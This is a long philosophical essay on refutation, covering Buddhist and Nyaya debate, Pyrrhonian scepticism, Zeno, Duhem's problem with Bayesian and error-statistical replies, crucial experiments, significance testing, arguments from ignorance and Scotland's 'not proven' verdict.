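- Nagarjuna makes claims, but does not mean them to describe a world that is divided into objects independently of human conventions.
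- He is recommending a way to debate, which is to refute opponents without ever adopting a thesis.
- He is pointing to a reality that language cannot express.

Westerhoff prefers the first reading because it best fits the surrounding argument. Kania (2024) objects in *Nāgārjuna's No-Thesis Statement (Vigraha-vyāvartanī 29) as an Absurd Consequence Revisited* that Nagarjuna's own commentary gives no hint of a special sense of "thesis", so an opponent would not have understood the reply. Kania also points out that in verse 24 Nagarjuna says he has not abandoned his position, which implies that he has one. On Kania's reading, verse 29 is itself a reductio. If "empty" meant "non-existent", as the opponent supposes, then Nagarjuna's thesis would not exist and could not have a fault. Whether Westerhoff or Kania is right, Nagarjuna asserts a view of his own as well as refuting others.

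Nagarjuna's followers disagreed about whether to argue for a thesis of their own. Buddhapalita, who wrote around 500, mostly drew unwelcome consequences from other people's views. Bhaviveka thought this was not enough. He said a member of the school should state that all things are empty and give independent arguments for it. Bhaviveka followed the logician Dignaga, who taught people to argue from an observed feature to an unobserved one, as when we infer fire from smoke on a mountain.

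Candrakirti defended Buddhapalita in the seventh century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a follower of Nagarjuna should show others the problems in their positions until they fall silent. In his view, such a critic needs no formal arguments and does not even have to be consistent. He quoted Aryadeva, an early member of the school, who had said that nobody can refute a person who makes no claims.

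If the aim is to show that things are empty, Bhaviveka is right. When a critic borrows every premise from an opponent, the opponent can take one back, as Charmides could with Socrates. But Candrakirti aimed to break people's habit of forming beliefs and becoming attached to them, and an argument might do that even if its premises are false. It is harder to see how he avoids having a thesis, since he also says it is ultimately true that nothing comes into being. He adds that words cannot convey this truth, but he has just stated it in words.

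### Attacking without a counter-thesis

Indian writers on debate used the term *vitanda* for attacking a position without defending one's own, and generally thought poorly of the practice. The *Nyaya Sutra*, the founding text of the Nyaya school of logic, defines it as a contest in which one side does not establish a counter-thesis. The text allows *vitanda* only for protecting the truth from attack, as farmers protect seedlings with a fence of thorny branches.

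Vatsyayana, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Nyaya Sutra*, argued that critics who really have no position defeat themselves. If they name a purpose when asked and stand by it, they have a position. If they say they only want to reveal an opponent's error, they accept that there is an error, that someone can recognise it and that there is a way of knowing it. If they accept none of this, their words are pointless.

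This shows that critics have to accept something, but not that they have to accept the opposite of what they attack. Mara's barrister can argue that the prosecution's evidence is unreliable without having a view about who broke into the shop. Kania notes that even Nagarjuna's opponent in the *Vigrahavyavartani* argues this way, attacking the doctrine of emptiness without defending another doctrine.

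Nyaya philosophers also used a form of reductio they called *tarka*. They said it supports knowledge but is not a source of it, unlike perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Suppose someone sees smoke on a hill and infers a fire, and a doubter suggests that smoke can arise without fire. A Nyaya philosopher would reply that if smoke could arise without fire, fire would not be its cause, and people who want smoke would not bother to light fires. Udayana, a later member of the school, held that a doubt has to end when it conflicts with the doubter's own behaviour.

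In this example the reductio removes a doubt. We know there is a fire on the hill from seeing the smoke and from past experience of smoke and fire together. That seems right, and it suggests that refutation can defend a claim that has other support, which is a more modest role than proving the claim.

The view is harder to apply to the irrationality of √2, which seems to be supported only by refuting the supposition that √2 equals a fraction. A Nyaya philosopher could answer that we know this by inference from facts about whole numbers, and that the false supposition is only a convenient way to present the inference. This answer is plausible because the proof can also be given directly, by counting prime factors.

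### Equally strong arguments

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician who lived around 200 CE, described a way of arguing meant to end in no belief at all. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* says that sceptics match each argument with an opposing one that seems equally convincing. Unable to prefer either, they suspend judgement and become calm. Sextus compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, where it left a perfect impression of foam.

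A sceptic therefore needs two arguments, while an ordinary critic needs only one. Sextus goes through the philosophers' arguments that motion is impossible, sets them against the plain appearance that things move, and suspends judgement about whether anything moves. If he had presented only the arguments against motion, he would have given his readers a reason to deny it.

Sextus's opponents replied to his arguments against proof with a dilemma. If the arguments prove that there are no proofs, there is at least one proof, and if they don't, nobody needs to worry about them. Sextus answered that arguments can be like purgative drugs, which flush themselves out of the body along with everything else. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to change someone's state of mind, but it gives a person who has heard both arguments and finds one stronger no reason to suspend judgement.

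Kant borrowed part of this procedure. His "sceptical method" was to watch or even provoke a conflict between opposed claims, but he distinguished it from scepticism because he hoped to reach certainty by finding the misunderstanding behind the dispute. When each side can refute the other, Kant infers that both assume something false. Sextus would look for an argument against that inference too, and with some reason, since two arguments may seem equally strong just because nobody has found the mistake in one of them. Kant therefore needs to identify the shared assumption and give a reason to think it false, which he tries to do.

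### Two readings of Zeno

Zeno was a fifth-century BC follower of Parmenides, who taught that reality is one and unchanging. In one of his surviving arguments, Zeno supposes that there are many things. There must then be exactly as many as there are, so their number is finite. But between any two things there is always another, so their number is also infinite. In another argument, a runner never reaches the finish because the runner has to cover half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on without end.

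Many readers have taken Zeno's arguments as proofs that there is no plurality and no motion. Read that way, each argument fails if even one of its premises is false. The argument against plurality assumes that if there are exactly as many things as there are, their number must be finite, which does not follow. In the argument against motion, the runner's infinitely many stages add up to a finite distance, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and at a steady speed the total time is finite too.

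Even a successful proof that there are not many things would leave open whether there is one thing or nothing. Aristotle noticed that one of Zeno's principles also counts against Parmenides' view that there is only one thing. Zeno held that if adding something to a thing makes no difference to that thing's size, what was added is nothing. By that standard, an indivisible one would be nothing.

Plato's *Parmenides* suggests another reading. Zeno says there that critics had mocked Parmenides by deriving absurdities from his view, and that he wrote his book to retaliate by showing that their own view, that there are many things, has even more absurd consequences. He needs only premises the critics accept to do this, and does not have to prove their view false. They then cannot dismiss Parmenides merely because his view leads to absurdities. Defenders of the total view in population ethics reply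 similarly when they point out that its rivals also have repugnant consequences.

The two readings are compatible, since Zeno could have wanted to silence the critics and also believed that Parmenides was right. But his arguments could silence the critics without showing that Parmenides was right. If the critics accepted a false premise, Zeno could fairly tell them that their views led to a contradiction, though the error would lie in that premise and not in plurality.

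### Whether a critic can avoid asserting anything

Critics who want to assert nothing can borrow both their premises and their rules of reasoning from the opponent. Candrakirti could say that he does not himself believe that a contradiction is unacceptable, but that his opponent does. This is consistent, but it means that the refutation gives no reason to think the opponent's view is wrong, either to Candrakirti or to anyone else who does not share the opponent's premises.

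Critics face a difficulty when they say what they have achieved, because "your beliefs conflict" is already an assertion. Sextus tries to avoid even this claim by reporting only how things appear to him, and Candrakirti by aiming at silence. But if they claim nothing, we can judge their arguments only by their effects, as we judge a drug. An opponent's silence does not show error, since people who are right may also be unable to think of a reply.

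Refutation is more stable when the critic makes a small claim, such as that certain statements cannot all be true or that an argument does not support its conclusion, and defends it in the ordinary way. The critic does not need a rival theory to do this. It also answers Vatsyayana's objection, because the critic has a purpose and accepts that there are ways of recognising an error.

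## Refutation by evidence

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, which comes from a book he published in 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argues that a failed prediction in physics shows only that certain statements cannot all be true. He remarks that reductio ad absurdum seems to be merely a means of refutation, but that geometers can also use it to prove theorems.

Duhem thought that physicists could not establish a hypothesis with certainty by using observations to refute its rivals, as a proof by contradiction uses an absurdity to refute a claim's denial. They would have to list every hypothesis that might explain a phenomenon and test them until only one was left. He argued that this is impossible because physicists never have a complete list and never test a hypothesis by itself.

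### Wiener's missing bands

Duhem granted that some tests are simple. Suppose a physiologist believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the back roots carry sensation. Cutting a front root should then paralyse part of the body without numbing it, and anyone can see whether it does. But a physicist cannot read an instrument without relying on theories about how it works. Physiologists rely on the same theories when they use a thermometer, but they can leave questions about them to physicists.

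Duhem's main example concerns polarised light, which physicists of the time took to be a vibration in a single direction at right angles to the ray. For any such ray they could identify a "plane of polarisation", but they disagreed about whether the vibration lay in this plane or at right angles to it. Franz Neumann thought it lay in the plane. Otto Wiener set out to refute him:

1. Suppose that Neumann is right.
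2. Let a polarised beam strike a glass plate at 45 degrees, so that the reflected beam leaves at right angles to the incoming one. Let the plane of polarisation be perpendicular to the plane that contains both beams.
3. Then the two beams vibrate along parallel lines. Where they overlap, they strengthen each other in some places and cancel in others.
4. So a photographic film in the overlap will show light and dark bands.
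5. The film shows no bands.
6. So Neumann is wrong.

If the vibration is instead at right angles to the plane of polarisation, the two beams vibrate at right angles to each other and cannot cancel, which explains the missing bands.

Duhem points out that Wiener made many other assumptions, including that the film darkens according to the brightness of the light, and that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, the energy of its motion. Henri Poincaré showed that giving up the last assumption saves Neumann's view. A vibrating medium also has potential energy, like a stretched spring, and if brightness depends on that instead, the missing bands are compatible with that view.

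Wiener's result therefore shows that at least one of his assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Physicists who are sure that the hypothesis under test is wrong are implicitly accepting everything else they used, and their conclusion deserves no more confidence than those other assumptions do.

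Later physics supports Duhem's caution. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light has an electric vibration and a magnetic one at right angles to it. The magnetic vibration lies in the plane of polarisation, where Neumann placed the vibration of light, but photographic film responds to the electric one. Like Mara's two neighbours, who both assumed a husband who did not exist, Neumann and Wiener shared a false assumption, namely that light has only one vibration.

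### Light in air and water

Duhem thought that even if physicists could be sure which hypothesis was at fault, they still could not prove its rival. He illustrated this with an experiment that many people believed had settled what light is.

Isaac Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Water attracts them as they enter, so light should travel faster in water than in air. On the rival theory, light is a wave in an elastic medium called the ether, and it should travel more slowly in water. Cassini (2015), in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales*, a defence of such experiments, gives the quantities. Water bends light by an amount that corresponds to a ratio of about 4 to 3, so if c is the speed of light in air, the theories predict:

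| Theory | Speed in water | Time in water if the water path is 4/3 as long as the air path | Time in water if it is 3/4 as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles | 4/3 c | the same as in air | 9/16 of the time in air |
| Waves | 3/4 c | 16/9 of the time in air | the same as in air |

In 1838 François Arago proposed sending two beams onto a rapidly spinning mirror, one of them through a tube of water. The mirror would turn a little further before the later beam arrived, so that beam's image would appear further to one side. Léon Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau separately carried out the experiment in 1850. Fizeau, working with Louis Breguet, tried two lengths of tube. With the longer one, the beam through water was displaced almost twice as far as the other, and with the shorter one the displacements were equal, as the wave theory predicted.

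Arago had announced that one outcome would show that light is a body and the other that it is a wave. Duhem replied that Foucault had compared two whole systems of optics. The prediction that light speeds up in water comes from the projectile hypothesis together with assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles. Duhem had no doubt that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with the result if they had thought it worth the trouble. Cassini suggests supposing that the attraction turns into repulsion at very short distances, though this would mean altering the theory of gravity to save a theory of light.

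Duhem then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the projectile hypothesis was the only doubtful part of Newton's optics, so that the experiment did refute it. Even then, he argued, the experiment would not prove that light consists of waves in an ether, because the two hypotheses could both be false: "The truth of a physical theory is not decided by heads or tails." Maxwell soon showed that light could be a periodic electrical disturbance, a possibility Arago had not listed.

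This may be a little unfair to Arago, because Maxwell's theory is also a wave theory and also implies that light is slower in water. How well Arago's conclusion has held up depends on how broadly we interpret it. Light certainly does not consist of the projectiles Newton proposed, which would speed up in water. It does behave as a wave of some kind, although physicists now also describe it as made up of particles called photons. But Arago meant waves in an elastic ether, which physicists have abandoned.

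### Sharing out the blame

Duhem's argument shows that logic alone does not identify the faulty premise. But in 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used probabilities to show how scientists might reasonably blame one premise much more than another.

His example concerns the moon, which appears to be speeding up very slightly from one century to the next. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought he had explained this with Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in his mathematics, and the corrected prediction did not match the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory. They gave up an auxiliary premise instead, which was that tidal friction and similar influences are too weak to affect the result noticeably. (If the tides are slowing the Earth's rotation, the days are getting longer, and a moon timed in days will seem to speed up.)

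Let T be Newton's theory and A the auxiliary premise. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out Dorling's calculation. An astronomer starts out 90 per cent sure of T and 60 per cent sure of A, and treats them as independent. T and A together rule out the observed anomaly, so its probability is 0 if both are true. It is 0.05 if A is false, whether or not T is true, and 0.001 if only T is false. Multiplying the starting probability of each combination by the probability it gives to the anomaly, we get:

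| Combination | Before | Probability of the anomaly | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 0.02006. The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003, so the astronomer blames A almost entirely.

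Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that A takes the blame because of the figure of 0.001 more than because of its lower starting probability. If we exchange only the starting probabilities, so that T has 0.6 and A has 0.9, T still falls only slightly, to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. Dorling reached the figure of 0.001 by estimating that only about 2 per cent of the astronomer's belief in rivals to Newton went to theories that would produce an effect of this kind, and that such a theory had a 1 in 20 chance of getting the size of the effect right. The rivals explained the anomaly so badly that giving up T would not have helped to explain it.

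To move the blame onto T, we can exchange the roles of T and A completely. T then starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, and the anomaly has a probability of 0.05 if T is false and 0.001 if only A is false. A ends at 0.897 and T at 0.003. We can also keep the original starting probabilities and suppose that, if A is true, every rival to T predicts the anomaly with certainty. T then falls from 0.9 to about 0.23, and A rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Dorling thought that Karl Marx's theory was in a similar position, because Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism and almost every rival theory predicted that they would not.

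Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that all this describes how people assign blame without justifying it. Someone who starts with the numbers reversed will blame Newton, and the calculation provides no way to decide whose numbers are right. Duhem had already said that a physicist's conclusion is only as good as his confidence in the other premises, and Mayo does not think expressing that confidence as numbers helps. She also finds the figure of 0.003 suspicious, because the astronomers had little evidence for or against A. That was a good reason not to blame T yet, but it was not good evidence that A was false.

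Her alternative is to test the auxiliary premise separately. An anomaly would then count against T only once A has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have revealed any error in A. Her example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers photographed stars near the sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as much as Einstein predicted. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror, but he had to show this from the data themselves because nobody accepted it on the strength of his belief.

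Mayo is right that the numbers need evidence behind them, but we can use Dorling's calculation to work out what evidence to look for. We need to know how well T and A are supported, and whether giving up T would make the anomaly less surprising, which is easy to overlook. The astronomers were right about the moon, since the tides do slow the Earth's rotation. They had good enough reasons for suspecting A to know where to look, but showing that A was false took separate work on the tides.

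### The option nobody has listed

Even when we can place the blame correctly, we still face Duhem's other difficulty, that the list of rivals may be incomplete. In an article for a general audience, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger quote Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once you have eliminated the impossible, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth". Holmes is describing elimination, which means accepting one option because we have refuted all the others on a list. Elimination fails if the truth was never on the list, a possibility statisticians call the catch-all. For example, a duke's secretary might leave a name off the guest list, leading an apprentice detective to wrongly accuse the butler.

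Suppose that in 1849 a physicist gives a probability of 0.45 to projectiles, 0.35 to waves in an ether and 0.20 to the catch-all. Foucault and Fizeau then refute the projectile theory, and we divide the remaining 0.55 in the same proportions as before:

| Theory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Projectiles | 0.45 | 0 |
| Waves in an ether | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Something nobody has listed | 0.20 | 0.36 |

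The ether theory was a distant second before the experiment and is now clearly the most probable theory. But the odds between it and the catch-all are still 7 to 4, as they were before, so refuting the projectile theory has given the physicist no information about whether the list was complete.

This assumes that the ether theory and the unlisted theories made the result equally probable. If the ether theory made the result certain, and the unlisted theories gave it only an even chance on average, the ether theory's probability would rise to 0.78. But nobody knows what unlisted theories would predict. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, thought that finding out would require predicting the future course of science. He proposed comparing only theories that people have stated, so that the catch-all drops out of the calculation. That avoids the problem, but it shows only that one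 theory is doing better than another, and both may be false.

Abner Shimony recommended leaving a fairly large share of the probability for the catch-all, whereas Mayo notes that Dorling's astronomer leaves only 0.1 for all rivals to Newton combined, listed or not. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford defended a large share on historical grounds. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of and missed another that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples were nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that organs throughout a parent's body send particles to its eggs or sperm. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.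 Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, at least in their theories about remote parts of nature.

Stanford's argument is hard to dismiss, because we cannot answer it by examining the alternatives one by one. But it is weaker where scientists already know a great deal about what an answer must look like, because they are less likely to miss an alternative. Darwin knew very little about cells, so a theory of heredity had few facts to fit.

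### Crucial experiments in biology and physics

This is how Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, defends one of the best-known experiments in molecular biology. By the mid-1950s biologists had three hypotheses about how a DNA molecule, which consists of two strands wound round each other, makes a copy of itself. In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary, light nitrogen. They spun samples of the DNA in a centrifuge, where molecules of different densities settle in different bands. The hypotheses predicted:

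| Hypothesis | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: the old molecule stays whole and the copy is entirely new | A heavy band and a light one | A heavy band and a light one |
| Semi-conservative: each molecule gets one old strand and one new one | One band halfway between | A halfway band and a light one |
| Dispersive: old and new pieces alternate within each molecule | One band halfway between | One band nearer to light |

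Meselson and Stahl saw one halfway band, and then a halfway band and a light one. Only the semi-conservative hypothesis predicted both results. But Duhem's first difficulty arises here too. The halfway band might have contained heavy and light molecules stuck together end to end, in which case the conservative hypothesis could still have been true. Nobody ruled this out until about five years later, when Ron Rolfe, a student of Meselson's, broke the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and found that its density did not change. Meselson and Stahl's needles had also broken the DNA into much shorter pieces than they realised, though luckily this does not affect density.

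Weber argues that the experiment was nevertheless strong evidence in 1957. Duhem had shown only that experiments cannot single out one hypothesis by deduction. Weber argues that they can do so by inference to the best explanation, which is less certain. The semi-conservative hypothesis, combined with what happens in the centrifuge, describes a mechanism that would produce exactly these bands. The conservative hypothesis can account for the bands only if the molecules stick together afterwards, and nothing in it explains why they should. We can therefore accept both the semi-conservative hypothesis and the assumption about the bands, since together they explain the data.

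Weber disagrees with Mayo on this point. He thinks the experiment would never count as good evidence by her standard, because even Rolfe's test relied on assumptions that someone could question, and so would any test of those assumptions. This criticism seems too harsh, because Mayo can say that a severe test makes an error unlikely without excluding it, just as Weber allows an inference to the best explanation to be fallible. Their real disagreement is about what to say between 1957 and Rolfe's result. Weber can explain why Meselson and Stahl were privately convinced that the semi-conservative hypothesis was right, while Mayo can explain why in print they said only how the nitrogen was distributed and left open what the units in the bands were.

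Weber also considers whether the three hypotheses were the only ones possible. Sherrilyn Roush had suggested that they were, because either all, some or none of an original strand must end up in the new molecule. Weber replies that the cell might destroy the original and make two entirely new molecules, a possibility the three hypotheses don't include. (The data count against it, since it would have produced only a light band.) Instead of Roush's argument, he relies on what biologists already knew about DNA. Any copying mechanism had to preserve the order of the molecule's units and fit the known chemistry of the double helix, and no other proposal met both requirements and also explained the bands. This didn't make the list complete in the way a geometer's list is, but it left few possibilities for the catch-all to cover.

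This is a good reply to Duhem when the background knowledge is as detailed as it was here. But Arago also had background knowledge, and it misled him by suggesting that motion travels either with a body or through a medium. So the strength of the reply depends on how well we know the constraints, which we have to judge case by case.

Cassini defends crucial experiments differently, by defining them less strictly. He calls an experiment crucial if it tests two or more rival theories at once, and successful if it supports one and counts against the others. It doesn't have to be decisive, that is, to give sufficient reason to accept or reject a theory. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) defends the same distinction and adds that a crucial experiment need not refute every possible rival. On this definition, Foucault's experiment was crucial even though it tested whole systems and left out Maxwell's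 theory.

It also established that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which both sides could accept without agreeing on what light is. Physicists still accept this result, though they now explain it quite differently. Cassini also claims that Foucault and Fizeau understood the limits that Duhem later pointed out, but this is less convincing in Foucault's case. Foucault did say that the opposite result would not necessarily have overthrown the wave theory, since physicists could have changed their assumptions about the ether. But he called the actual result decisive and did not allow that the projectile theory could be saved in a similar way.

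Cassini rejects a popular view, which he finds in Karl Popper, that when two theories share all their auxiliary premises and only one makes the right prediction, the other theory must be at fault. Suppose two people disagree about whether a shelf is 98 or 100 centimetres long, and both trust the same tape measure. The shelf is 100 centimetres long, but the tape has stretched and reads 98. The false view passes the test and the true one fails it because both people are wrong about the tape.

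Cassini's definition makes crucial experiments possible, but mainly by giving up what made people want them. Arago wanted to know what light is, but a crucial experiment in Cassini's sense could only give him evidence that one of two theories did better than the other.

### Looking for alternatives and finding none

Scientists sometimes trust a theory because years of searching have produced no alternative to it. Particle physicists expected to find something like the Higgs particle long before they detected it, largely because they knew of no other way to make their theory fit the data. Defenders of string theory, which nobody can yet test directly, argue similarly. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that a failed search for alternatives can be evidence for a theory.

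Their proof connects the failed search to the theory through the number of alternatives that exist. It mainly assumes that having more alternatives never makes a search more likely to fail or a theory more likely to predict correctly, and that in at least some cases it makes both outcomes less likely. It also assumes that we are not certain there are infinitely many alternatives. A failed search then suggests that there are few, which makes it more probable that the theory's predictions are correct.

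Suppose, for example, we think a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. We give its predictions an 80 per cent chance of holding up if there are no alternatives and a 20 per cent chance if there are many, so their overall chance is 50 per cent. Scientists then search for alternatives and find none. This result was certain if there are none, and we assume it had a 40 per cent chance if there are many. The probability that the theory has no alternatives rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the chance that its predictions hold up rises from 50 to 63 per cent.

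But the search may also have failed because the problem is hard. If scientists had a 90 per cent chance of missing alternatives that do exist, the same failure raises the theory's chances only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Dawid and his co-authors acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too difficult more than it supports the theory. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* objects that the proof shows there is some confirmation, but not that it is more than negligible. If scientists often miss alternatives that exist, as Stanford's history suggests, the figure should be closer to 90 per cent than to 40.

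Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot convince anyone who does not already believe that theories can gain support without empirical tests. The proof still shows which assumptions such a person has to reject. Dawid and his co-authors assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, but this assumption may not matter much, since *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without it.

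Their conclusion is also more modest than Holmes's. They count two theories with the same predictions as one, since otherwise anyone could easily invent endless alternatives by adding parts that make no observable difference. The argument therefore supports the claim that a theory predicts correctly, but does not show that the theory is true.

### When the consequence is only improbable

Many hypotheses do not rule anything out. They only make some results improbable. One might hope to refute them with a weaker reductio, which runs: if the hypothesis is true, this result will probably not occur; it has occurred; so the hypothesis is probably false. The psychologist Jacob Cohen attacked this form of argument in a 1994 article called "The Earth Is Round (p < .05)". One of his examples goes:

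1. If a person is an American, then that person is probably not a member of Congress.
2. This person is a member of Congress.
3. So this person is probably not an American.

Both premises are true. Congress has 535 voting members and the United States has roughly 340 million people, so a randomly chosen American has about a 1 in 640,000 chance of being a member. Yet the conclusion is absurd, because only Americans can sit in Congress.

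If we remove "probably" from the argument, it becomes valid, but its first premise, that no American sits in Congress, is then false. A hypothesis that rules out what we observe is false whatever the alternatives are. But if it only makes the observation improbable, we have to ask whether the alternatives make it more probable. Foreigners have no chance of sitting in Congress, so a seat there is excellent evidence that someone is an American. Newton's theory survived the anomaly in the moon's motion for a similar reason, since its rivals explained it no better.

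Cohen was attacking the way researchers interpret significance tests. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, usually that some treatment makes no difference, and then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. This argument is a kind of reductio in which an improbable result takes the place of a contradiction.

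A low p-value does not mean that the null hypothesis is improbable. Cohen illustrated this with a screening test for schizophrenia, which he took to affect 2 per cent of adults. The test correctly detects 95 per cent of those who have the illness and wrongly gives a positive result for 3 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people it gives:

| | Number of people | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
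| With schizophrenia | 200 | 190 |
| Without schizophrenia | 9,800 | 294 |

Suppose someone tests positive for schizophrenia, and the null hypothesis is that they do not have it. If the null hypothesis is true, a positive result has only a 3 per cent chance, so by the usual convention we should reject the hypothesis. But 294 of the 484 people who test positive do not have the illness, so the null hypothesis still has a probability of about 61 per cent.

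The statistician R. A. Fisher, who did much to popularize these tests, concluded more carefully from a low p-value that either something rare has happened or the null hypothesis is false. That is correct, but it doesn't establish which is more likely. Mayo's severe tests do better with Cohen's first example, because they require the data to fit the hypothesis we accept, and being in Congress doesn't fit being a foreigner. They do less well with the second. A positive result fits schizophrenia and is rare among people who don't have it, but someone who tests positive still probably doesn't have it.

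Researchers usually want to do more than reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a psychologist believes that a breathing exercise improves memory by reducing anxiety. She teaches it to half of her students, finds that they remember more words than the others, and gets a p-value of 0.01. Even if the null hypothesis is false, only its contradictory follows, that the exercise makes some difference. Her hypothesis is one of many contraries of the null hypothesis. The exercise may have improved memory by keeping the students awake, or by making them feel that somebody expected them to do well. To support her claim about anxiety, she needs a result that these rivals do not predict, for example that the exercise helps anxious students much more than calm ones.

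She also has to consider her auxiliary premises. She calculated the p-value on the assumption that she had assigned students to the two groups at random and marked their answers in the same way. If she let them choose their group, the keener students may have volunteered for the exercise, and the result could be very improbable under her calculation even though the exercise does nothing.

Repeating a test can make up for much of the weakness of a single improbable result. If two tests for schizophrenia are independent given whether the person is ill, the probability that the person does not have it falls from 61 per cent after one positive result to about 5 per cent after two. But if the false positives come from a medicine that some people take every day, the second test will probably repeat any error in the first, and we would learn more by asking what the person is taking.

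## What follows when an attempt at refutation fails

Suppose Mara's neighbour admits that his clock was wrong, and the detective spends another week looking for other evidence against her alibi and finds none. How much more credible the alibi becomes depends on whether a week of looking would probably have exposed a lie.

### The argument from ignorance

Someone who concludes that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it, or false because nobody has proved it, is making an argument from ignorance. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) begins with two examples: "Nobody has ever proved that God does not exist, so God exists," and "Nobody has ever proved that God exists, so God does not exist." The arguments have the same form and their premises could both be true at once, but their conclusions contradict each other, so the form is invalid.

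Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch scholars of argumentation, use their rules for critical discussion to explain why failing to defend a standpoint does not prove its opposite. One party defends a standpoint and the other doubts it. If the defence fails, the defender must withdraw the standpoint, and if it succeeds, the doubter must withdraw the doubt. Neither party has to do anything more. If a journalist accuses a mayor of taking a bribe and cannot support the accusation, the journalist must withdraw it, but this does not show that the mayor is honest.

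Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the friends' error "absolutizing the failure of a defense", and find two mistakes in it. The friends make a claim of their own without accepting the burden of proving it. They also assume that a discussion must end with one side's view established, when it may end with nobody entitled to a view. The matching error is to treat a successful defense as proof. A journalist who has answered every objection from one sceptical editor has removed that editor's doubts, but has not thereby proved the accusation.

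The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton thought that many arguments from ignorance are reasonable. One of his examples concludes that the chemical quintozene is not harmful to people because nobody has shown that it is. Researchers had run experiments on it, so we can add the premise that if it were harmful, somebody would have found evidence of harm, which makes the argument valid. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would say that with this premise it is no longer an argument from ignorance. *Conceptualizing fallacies* finds that the two sides judge particular cases much alike and differ mainly over what to call them.

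*Conceptualizing fallacies* also holds that a premise of this kind can rescue only arguments with a negative conclusion, which seems wrong. If an engineer examines every joint of a bridge and finds no cracks, the premise that she would have found a crack in an unsafe bridge supports the positive conclusion that the bridge is safe. The argument depends on whether somebody looked in the right place, and concluding that the bridge is "safe" requires the same inspection as concluding that it is "not unsafe".

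In another of Walton's examples, nobody has checked whether a gun is loaded, and he thinks it reasonable to treat it as loaded. That is reasonable, but only because treating a loaded gun as unloaded could kill someone. A person can handle a gun as if it were loaded without believing that it is. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* likewise defends some arguments from ignorance in which we cannot assume that a truth would have been discovered.

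### What an acquittal means

A criminal court has to act even when the evidence is inconclusive. Because the burden of proof is on the prosecution, the court must acquit the accused unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks it 80 per cent likely that Mara broke into the shop should therefore vote to acquit her. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst do not count this as an argument from ignorance, because the court concludes only that the prosecution has not proved her guilt, not that she is innocent.

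Until recently, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of either "not guilty" or "not proven". *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) describes "not proven" as a historical accident. In the seventeenth century, juries began to report whether particular facts were proven or not proven, and left the judge to decide whether the accused was guilty. In a 1728 trial, a jury reasserted its right to say "not guilty", but "not proven" remained in use. The two verdicts had the same legal effect, and the law did not define any difference between them.

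Jurors still saw a difference between "not proven" and "not guilty". In a study that Chalmers and colleagues draw on, 863 people formed 64 mock juries, watched a film of a rape or assault trial and discussed their verdict. Half of the juries could choose "not proven". Some jurors wanted that verdict in the rape case to avoid implying that the woman had lied. One juror summed up its meaning as "you walk away innocent, but everybody knows", and another rejected it because it would hang over the man for the rest of his life.

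Taken literally, "not proven" describes every acquittal accurately. But because juries could also choose "not guilty", they seemed to cast suspicion on the accused when they chose "not proven" and to declare him innocent when they didn't, though they had not been asked to decide whether he was innocent. Chalmers and colleagues considered having only "proven" and "not proven", but preferred to abolish "not proven".

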